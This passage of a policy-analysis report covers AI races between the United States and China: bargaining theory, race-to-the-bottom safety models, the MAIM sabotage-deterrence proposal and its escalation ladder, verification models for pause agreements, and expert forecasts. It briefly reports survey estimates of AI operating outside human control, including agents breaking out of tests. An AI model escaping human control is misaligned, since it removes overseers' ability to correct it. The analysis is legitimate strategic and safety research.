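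Fearon describes a related problem that can arise without a long-term shift in power. Two gunslingers might both prefer peace to a duel, yet each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Between states, no peaceful settlement is self-enforcing if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. For example, if a state would win 60% of the time by attacking and 45% by defending, the 15-point difference exceeds combined losses of 10 points. Cyber weapons could create such an advantage, because a defender who discovers the flaw they exploit can fix it before they are used.

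Secrecy makes both problems worse. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan might have got a better deal by convincing Russia of its strength. But Russia had no reason to believe announcements alone, and revealing the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A government with a secret AI advantage would face a similar dilemma. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI and treats the commitment problem as the more serious one.

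### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains from compute

Pruet and colleagues use similar reasoning in a scenario with two countries. The leader in AI can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The follower, which can never catch up, can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If more compute brings gradual gains, the follower has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If AI quickly brings a decisive advantage, the follower may expect to lose more by waiting than by attacking.

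The speed of the power shift depends on how fast compute grows and on how much power each increase brings. Suppose a thousandfold increase in compute would shift the balance by 40 points, spread evenly over each multiplication of compute:

| Yearly growth in compute | Time for a thousandfold increase | Shift per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 7.5 years | 5 points |
| 5× | 4.3 years | 9 points |
| 25× | 2.1 years | 19 points |

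With a war cost of 10 points, the first two rows pass the simple yearly test and the last one fails, even though the relationship between compute and power is the same in all three. So a gradual scaling curve does not prevent a dangerous shift in power if AI research speeds itself up and effective compute grows much faster. If all 40 points came from crossing a single threshold, even slow growth in compute would eventually cause an abrupt shift.

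Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few things and ordinary at the rest. Their example is cyber attack, and the UK institute's tests give it some support. With spiky AI, the total shift depends on how much of the military balance the spike affects. In this example, a sudden cyber advantage worth 8 points would stay below the cost of war, but it could exceed that cost if it also disabled the rival's command systems.

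A small improvement in how far ahead an AI can plan could also produce an abrupt gain by opening up new options. Some plans look attractive for several steps and then go wrong, as can happen when an army reorganises its supplies. If one side's AI can reliably plan ten decisions ahead and the other's only eight, the first side can set traps that take effect at the ninth decision, which the other side's AI could not predict. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and no test described so far has measured the effect in a military setting.

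### How rivals trade safety for speed

A race can end badly even if nobody attacks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models rivals that skimp on safety because each wants to finish first.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

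The safety that teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own skill c, it chooses c/(ne − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

None of these can exceed 1. With full enmity, the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

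| Teams | Maximum skill (μ) | No team knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding rivals makes the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win, and a team benefits from its own safety work only if it wins. The race is safer when skill matters more, because cutting corners on safety then has less effect on who wins.

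More information can raise or lower the risk. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a middling level of safety, whereas one that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have a chance of winning. If all the teams know that two are nearly level, the leader has to give up almost all safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, but under the formulas, more information sometimes reduces it. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of one half, the risk is zero when nobody knows anything, 56% when each team knows only its own skill and 42% when both know everything. Learning the rival's skill lowers the risk in this case because a team with a comfortable lead then knows it is well ahead.

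If governments show each other their AI projects, the openness could calm a leader that is well ahead but frighten one that is barely ahead. In the race model, a large lead lets the leader spend more on safety, but in Powell's model it may give the follower a reason to attack before the lead grows further.

The race model does not include compute as a variable and gives no dates. It also assumes a single winner and leaves out attacks, treaties and second chances. It can help identify which conditions make rivals careless, but its percentages are not estimates of real risk.

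### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could hold such a race back. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. This threat should deter each side from trying to dominate the other through AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

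They reason that other states would see a danger to their survival whether or not the rival could control its superintelligence, because a rival in control might dominate everyone else and an uncontrolled AI might threaten everyone.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage is meant to prevent a dangerous capability from being developed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In Powell's terms, sabotage slows a shift in power with less damage than war would cause, unless the victim responds by going to war.

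The possible attacks range widely in severity. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists them in ascending order:

1. cyber attacks on training runs and data centres
2. deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables
3. repeated assassinations of leading researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
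6. nuclear explosions high above a country that destroy electronics over a huge area

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on such a ladder in advance, discuss what would provoke each step, and gradually add inspections. They see MAIM as a temporary measure that could hold for some years, until states can set up a system they can verify.

### Can states see a rival's project?

Hendrycks and Khoja report that the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues worry that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, warns that a sudden jump in capability could surprise everyone.

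Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large AI projects are hard to hide. They need billions of dollars of hardware, their data centres give off a lot of heat, and security at most AI companies is lax. Spies would also watch these projects whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. On this view, poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence.

The reply is convincing about detecting data centres, but much less so about detecting what they are used for. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or automating research. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate how much AI had sped up the company's work. A foreign intelligence agency might steal better evidence, but it would also have to interpret it correctly.

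According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM would also require projects to be secure enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other private groups, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want companies to adopt the highest level of cyber security. Companies and their governments seem unlikely to accept that advice willingly.

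### Where is the threshold?

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no comparable trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) fails the standard conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Delaney adds that a country could increase its compute in many small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack.

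Hendrycks and Khoja draw a specific red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyber attack has taken down the American power grid.

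The grid example is an imperfect comparison, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company can hand over research to AI gradually. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this is already under way. A red line at full automation would be clearer than one at partial automation, but it might leave the rival little time to respond. Critics worry that the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. Their case depends heavily on those projections being right.

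### Would sabotage stay limited?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that past sabotage has usually happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. The threat of sabotage also may not deter states. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

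Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down. Small early attacks would also show the state how seriously its rivals took the matter and leave time to negotiate. If it kept going and refused all inspections, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. Their argument makes sense for a state that wants to avoid war but has misjudged its rivals, but the same attacks would give a state that thinks it is about to become unbeatable a reason to hurry.

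*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it. Better signals may not solve this problem, because there may always be someone who has not received or understood them. The paper also accepts that an uncontrolled race carries its own risk of escalation, so rejecting MAIM would not remove the danger.

Delaney estimates the chance that the whole mechanism works, using China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But the second step already requires attacks to delay American AI by six months, so Delaney's figures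 imply a 42% chance of that much delay, and a 25% chance that the delay occurs and the United States backs down. The remaining 17%, in which the delay occurs but the United States does not back down, would include cases in which the two countries escalate.

### Why compute growth wears down an agreement

Delaney thinks lasting restraint would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise fear a secret breakout by the other. Even with inspectors, a breakout would become faster as compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect for two countries that agree to pause.

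In Gan's main example, the leader stops when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the follower stops six months behind. Both keep doing safety research, and their compute keeps doubling every six months:

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

If the follower cheats, its capability F_B grows at the speed

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

F is the leader's frozen capability, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, about 10.6%. Own research speeds up with the square root of compute, so it doubles in a year, and it also gets faster as the follower's models improve. In a simpler version with a constant research speed a and a gap G, the follower catches up after

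ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

During the pause, G stays the same but a rises, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. An outside observer would see the same gap in capability throughout.

Inspectors have to catch a cheat before it catches up. Let m be the rate at which they would detect cheating, per month, and w the time available. They succeed with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Gan then assigns each country four payoffs: 2.5 for mutual restraint (C), 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers (B), 1.0 for an open race (R), and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Restraint can hold only if some level of monitoring satisfies

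ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/27

There must be enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but neither country would pay for so much that an open race would be better. With Gan's payoffs, this minimum and maximum are equal when the follower's catch-up time (w) is 6.9 months. Catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, and after that neither country would pay for enough monitoring.

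| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart after detecting cheating | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

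These dates should not be taken as forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, and takes the follower's lag and initial catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in Gan's simulation the original leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top experts. The minimum level of monitoring is only enough to make a secret breakout not worth the risk, and an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time.

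The result is more surprising when Gan replaces the assumed disaster risks with those from the simulation, in which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous, after about six months. Restraint can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

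The general mechanism is more believable than any of these dates. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a company starting a year late could repeat its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and after two years with a thirty-second. Inspectors would therefore be looking for a smaller and smaller share of a country's chips. During the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, inspections would have to get much better or cheaper. In the model, freezing the number of chips as well as the research would stop the required compute from falling, but governments would have to give up the economic benefits of more computing.

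### American and Chinese conduct

American officials talk as if they are in an arms race with China. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the AI Race*, and *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a US commission's call for an AI "Manhattan Project". Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days is better evidence of a race than either, because he accepted safety risks for speed, much as the race model predicts. China's plans to modernise its armed forces with AI by 2035 also fit a race, although a large military would probably adopt the technology even without a rival.

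Spending fits theories of arms racing less neatly, because most of the money comes from companies that want customers and fear each other. Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's research and development budget at about $140 billion for 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion between them for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The companies' spending could still alarm China, since the same data centres could serve the American military. Commercial competition may therefore produce the effects of an arms race without either government intending one.

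Arms racing alone does not easily explain American chip policy. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would not normally let its rival buy better chips, yet Washington approved H200 sales to China. Either officials did not expect such a rapid shift, or commercial interests outweighed their fear of it.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are similarly mixed. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain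 freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

Keeping valuable technology from a rival is consistent with arms racing, but the draft's lenient treatment of open-source models is not, because American developers can study those models most easily. The draft may also be meant to give China bargaining power, or to keep companies from moving their best technology overseas. The draft already has some effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

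The clearest signs of restraint are diplomatic. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel addresses Fearon's information problem. If the two governments had held a quick call about the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded that spring, China could at least have disputed the false report, though American officers might not have believed China.

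Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Around the same time, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). His position is roughly that of a country in Gan's model, where a country prefers mutual restraint to a race but will not stop alone.

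None of this yet addresses the commitment problem. The announced measures do not limit compute or research, so they would not slow a shift in power, and they include no inspections. A dialogue could lead to both limits and inspections, but a government that intends to keep racing also gives up little by taking part.

Preventive attack has even less support in the record. Delaney describes physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside current norms, although cyber attacks are already common. Iran has targeted data centres with drones, but the wartime value of that infrastructure can explain the attack without any theory about superintelligence. The lack of preventive attacks may mean that governments expect gradual change, fear retaliation, or have not made up their minds. Pruet and colleagues warn that uncertainty about AI may have produced "a period of false stability",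 in which governments put off costly decisions because they don't know what is coming.

The most specific promise from November is about the use of weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

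## What experts and forecasters expect, and when

Theories of racing and the diplomatic record don't supply dates, so researchers usually get them through expert elicitation. They collect structured judgements, typically probabilities or years, from chosen experts or forecasters. The groups that answered in 2026 expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything between about 2028 and 2038. They have answered far fewer questions about what would then happen between states.

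### How researchers turn opinions into numbers

Organisers of forecasting projects choose specialists for their knowledge and generalist forecasters for their track record. "Superforecasters" are people who outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments, or who have since shown equal skill. The forecasting website Metaculus draws its team of Pro Forecasters from the top 2% of its users. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month.

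"Instability" is too vague to forecast, so forecasting organisers often imagine a scenario and then look for events that would signal it. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote three scenarios for its crowd-forecasting pilot, Foretell, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*. In one, tensions between the United States and China subside, and in another, globalisation breaks down.

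The wording of a forecasting question determines which events count. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

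Most organisers report the median answer, which a few extreme views cannot move but which hides the spread. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, also used a method that keeps the spread. They asked each person for the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and fitted a lopsided bell curve to that person's answers. They then repeatedly picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve. The pooled result reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the two contribute about equally to the spread in LEAP's forecasts.

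The share of respondents who expect an event by a given year is different from the probability they assign to it. When 63% of respondents expect human-level AI by 2032, that is the share who named 2032 or an earlier year as their best guess, not the chance they give it. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that respondents to a study saw a 20% chance of AI doing something "catastrophic" within five years, but its headline presents the figure as the share of scientists, one in five, who think AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

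### Neural networks in nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, worked with Metaculus to produce some of the few published probabilities about AI and nuclear weapons. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked Pro Forecasters how likely the United States and China each were to have built a neural network into their nuclear command, control and communications systems by 1 January 2028. The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

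These figures partly reflect secrecy, because a "yes" requires credible public reports by 2038. One forecaster thought there was a 60% chance that the United States would adopt neural networks and a 35% chance that the public would find out if it did, for a combined 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, for a combined chance of about 10%. The headline figure is higher for the United States even though the panel as a whole also thought China more likely to adopt neural networks, since it has made AI a strategic priority and has fewer old systems to replace.

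The criteria for adoption are also easy to meet. A network that removes noise from a signal would count if it was an essential component, even if an older system checked its output. The answer could therefore be "yes" even if no machine had any part in a decision to launch.

The forecasters also predicted when each country would field weapons on an uncrewed naval vessel outside tests and exercises. Their median dates were September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China. Both dates have passed, but that alone does not settle the questions or prove the forecasts wrong, because the forecasters gave a 25% chance to November 2027 or later for the United States and a 29% chance to after January 2028 for China. A "yes" again depends on credible public reports, and in 2022 some forecasters suspected that both navies had already fielded such a vessel without anyone reporting it. The questions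 about nuclear command could stay open for another eleven years.

The panel gave a 19% chance that an air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces would cause military casualties before 2028. The forecasters thought uncrewed systems might lower this risk, because shooting down a drone doesn't kill anyone.

### Nuclear catastrophe and the end of deterrence

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period. The median participant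 spent nine hours on two surveys.

Williams and colleagues also asked how certain events would change these forecasts. The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, to which the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2030, would roughly double it. The median forecast would not change if missile submarines became more detectable.

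This result is hard to reconcile with the attention that writers on AI give to submarines. Submarines could become "more detectable" and still be far from the near-perfect tracking that a disarming strike requires, and participants may think that nuclear wars start mainly because of political conflict. The median can also stay the same even if a minority of participants raise their estimates sharply. Still, the result suggests that most of these specialists would not treat better undersea sensors alone as a reason to expect nuclear war.

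Small differences between panels' forecasts are not very informative. Williams and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which 88 other superforecasters estimated about a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2050. Their own superforecasters estimated only a 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, a far milder event that should be much more likely. The five-year difference between the deadlines can hardly explain why the second estimate was lower.

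Neither of those questions mentions AI, but a Metaculus question from will_aldred (2024) does: *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. By October 2025 the forecast was a 30% chance that deterrence would no longer hold, based on only 34 people. A related Metaculus question put the chance of a third world war within five years of AGI at 8%. Someone who held both views would have to see at least a 22% chance that deterrence lapses without a world war.

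The 30% estimate is weak evidence. Anyone with an account can answer, people interested in AGI are probably more likely to do so, and if nobody had tested deterrence, deciding whether it "no longer holds" would take judgement. But this is one of the few questions that concern the outcome that matters.

### What security specialists expected in 2026

Between April and July 2026, IST surveyed 111 American security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. It invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably attracted people who already considered AI important. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which backs a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

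Asked how AI would affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 54% said it would raise it, 7% said it would reduce it and 27% were unsure. They agreed much less about what kind of conflict to expect:

| Expected effect of AI on conflict | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 32% |
| New great-power conflict | 23% |
| More frequent regional conflicts | 19% |
| No significant change | 15% |

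Their leading military worry, which 62% placed among their top three, was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can manage. In the nuclear field, they feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. Of the 42 people who answered the optional section on cyber security, 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although 88% expected it to significantly improve defence.

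The median respondent gave a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The wording may explain some of that spread, since "outside human control" could describe one agent that breaks out of a test or a system that nobody can ever switch off. Several cases of the milder sort became public within weeks of the survey's close. Twenty-six percent of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050.

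In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked over 350 foreign policy experts from around the world how widely the ability to build leading AI models would spread by 2035. Answering on a slider from zero to 100, 46% expected two or three actors to have that ability and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have it. Only 10% chose a score near the middle, so an average would reflect few experts' views.

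The council suggests that the experts may disagree about whether scaling laws will hold. If larger training runs keep producing better models, only the countries and companies with the most chips can stay ahead. If the gains shrink, others can catch up. The experts could also be defining a leading model differently. Over half of them (53%) thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate these abilities further, which would make war a cause of the AI gap as well as a possible result.

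OpenAI's interviews with senior security figures produced no probabilities. Pruet and colleagues report that no interviewee felt able to predict the future confidently or say what the best course of action was. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Many interviewees stressed AI adoption. The interviewees also worried that AI would make going to war politically easier. Interviews like these are good for finding risks that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot show how likely anyone thinks those risks are.

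### Dates for the technology itself

Forecasts of powerful AI are much more common than forecasts of its strategic effects, and in November 2026 some forecasters moved their dates for powerful AI much earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all the contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

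Some AI specialists had earlier pointed to 2027. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by that year.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
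| Brundage | September 2025 | Most economically valuable computer work | 2027 |
| IST respondents | April to July 2026 | Human-level AI in all domains | 2032 (median) |
| IST respondents | April to July 2026 | AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains | 2038 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
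| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

The security practitioners and the AI Futures Project give dates about ten years apart for roughly the same milestone. Twenty of IST's respondents said that human-level AI would never develop into the more advanced kind. In September, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their respondents' timelines were close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project as an example. The project then changed its forecast, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. METR had published such an estimate for Anthropic five days earlier, nearly four months after IST stopped collecting answers. Some practitioners might also have changed their dates if they had seen it.

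The November forecasts come from small teams whose members discuss the evidence with each other, so their agreement is less informative than agreement among independent forecasters. The forecasts also give dates for only the first steps from compute to strategic risk.

### Almost no question mentions compute

A planner who wants to know how a larger training run would affect nuclear stability needs a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely a given strategic outcome is if AI reaches a given level of capability. The main forecasting exercises rarely include questions of this kind.

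| Exercise | Outcome | Condition concerning AI |
|---|---|---|
| IST and Metaculus, 2022 | Neural networks in nuclear command | None |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | None |
| Metaculus, opened 2024 | Nuclear deterrence no longer holds | Five years after AGI |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI-related global catastrophe | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 |
| IST, 2026 | Risk of US-China escalation | None |
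| Council on Foreign Relations, 2026 | Spread of leading AI by 2035 | None |

None of these questions mentions an amount of compute. Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that AI could upset nuclear stability by 2040, but they did not use a compute level either. Only Metaculus ties a strategic outcome to a capability milestone.

LEAP comes next closest. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

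| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel expects rapid progress to make a catastrophe about twelve times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by the later dates. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. However, the figures do not isolate the strategic risk, because a catastrophe on this scale could come from a war, an engineered disease or a loss of control over AI.

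The gap exists partly because Metaculus needs public facts to settle a question, and most developers keep their training compute secret. Capability milestones are also a problem because people define AGI differently. Each contributor to the 2025 essay collection could choose a definition, and one of IST's respondents objected that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy". The gap also reflects a lack of knowledge, since Pruet and colleagues list the amount of computing needed to reach key capability thresholds among the questions that AI developers still have to answer.

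Organisers could avoid much of this problem by using an independent estimate of compute. They might ask forecasters for the probability that Russia or China publicly adopts a launch-on-warning policy by 2032, first assuming that Epoch AI has recorded a training run above 10^28 FLOP by 2029 and then assuming that it has not. The difference between the two answers would be more useful than two separate forecasts by different people, but it would not isolate the effect of compute, since a world with such a large run might also have a tenser rivalry.

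### Why the groups disagree

Most comparisons between AI specialists, security specialists and generalist forecasters are unreliable, because each group has usually answered different questions. On two occasions, organisers gave the same question to specialists, superforecasters and members of the public:

| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 | 5% (nuclear experts) | 1% | 10% |
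| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% (AI experts) | 70% | 35% |

Superforecasters gave the highest answer of the three groups on the AI question, although they are often described as sceptics about disaster and were sceptical about nuclear war. The difference is probably due to their method, since good generalists tend to start with how often something has happened and then adjust. In the 2022 exercise, the Metaculus forecasters estimated the chance of Chinese military action in disputed territory by counting past border clashes and wars. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the same method gives a low figure for nuclear catastrophe. But the AI question's threshold of 50 deaths is low for a technology that companies are putting into power grids, cars and weapons. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the harm to come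 from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyber attacks, followed by military systems.

No such historical count exists for superhuman AI. AI specialists rely more on trends in capability and on evidence from inside companies, which can change a forecast by years in a single week. They also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found in November 2025 that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. Those leaders know more about their unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

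Security specialists may accept an early date for powerful AI and still doubt that it would overturn deterrence. In the 2025 essays, Brundage focuses on how the speed of AI development encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Fearon expects that practical obstacles to a disarming strike would prevent even a state with enormous AI advantages from safely invading a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about individuals and small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction. Fearon could be right about deterrence even if Brundage is right about powerful AI arriving in 2027.

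The two professions agree more about the danger of mistaken beliefs. Brundage and the security scholar Karl Mueller both think such beliefs could provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, shares this concern but draws the unusual conclusion that a faster and more open race might be safer, because rivals would spend less time guessing. Brundage disagrees because he thinks the speed itself is the problem.

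Two surveys give no sign that AI researchers, the people closest to the technology, are keener than security practitioners to develop it quickly, though the questions differed. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of leading models. Among IST's security practitioners, 32% leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% wanted a balance.

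When IST asked its practitioners whether reliable warning signs would appear before human-level AI arrived, they split evenly, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. The answer matters a great deal for governments that plan to wait for better evidence before they act.

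## How past forecasts have fared, and how the uncertainties combine

Governments that plan to wait for warning signs rely on forecasters to recognise those signs in time. Since early 2025, AI models have improved faster than most forecasters expected. Forecasts of the models' effects outside tests have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

### Forecasts of what models could do

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked 18 months of predictions against events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

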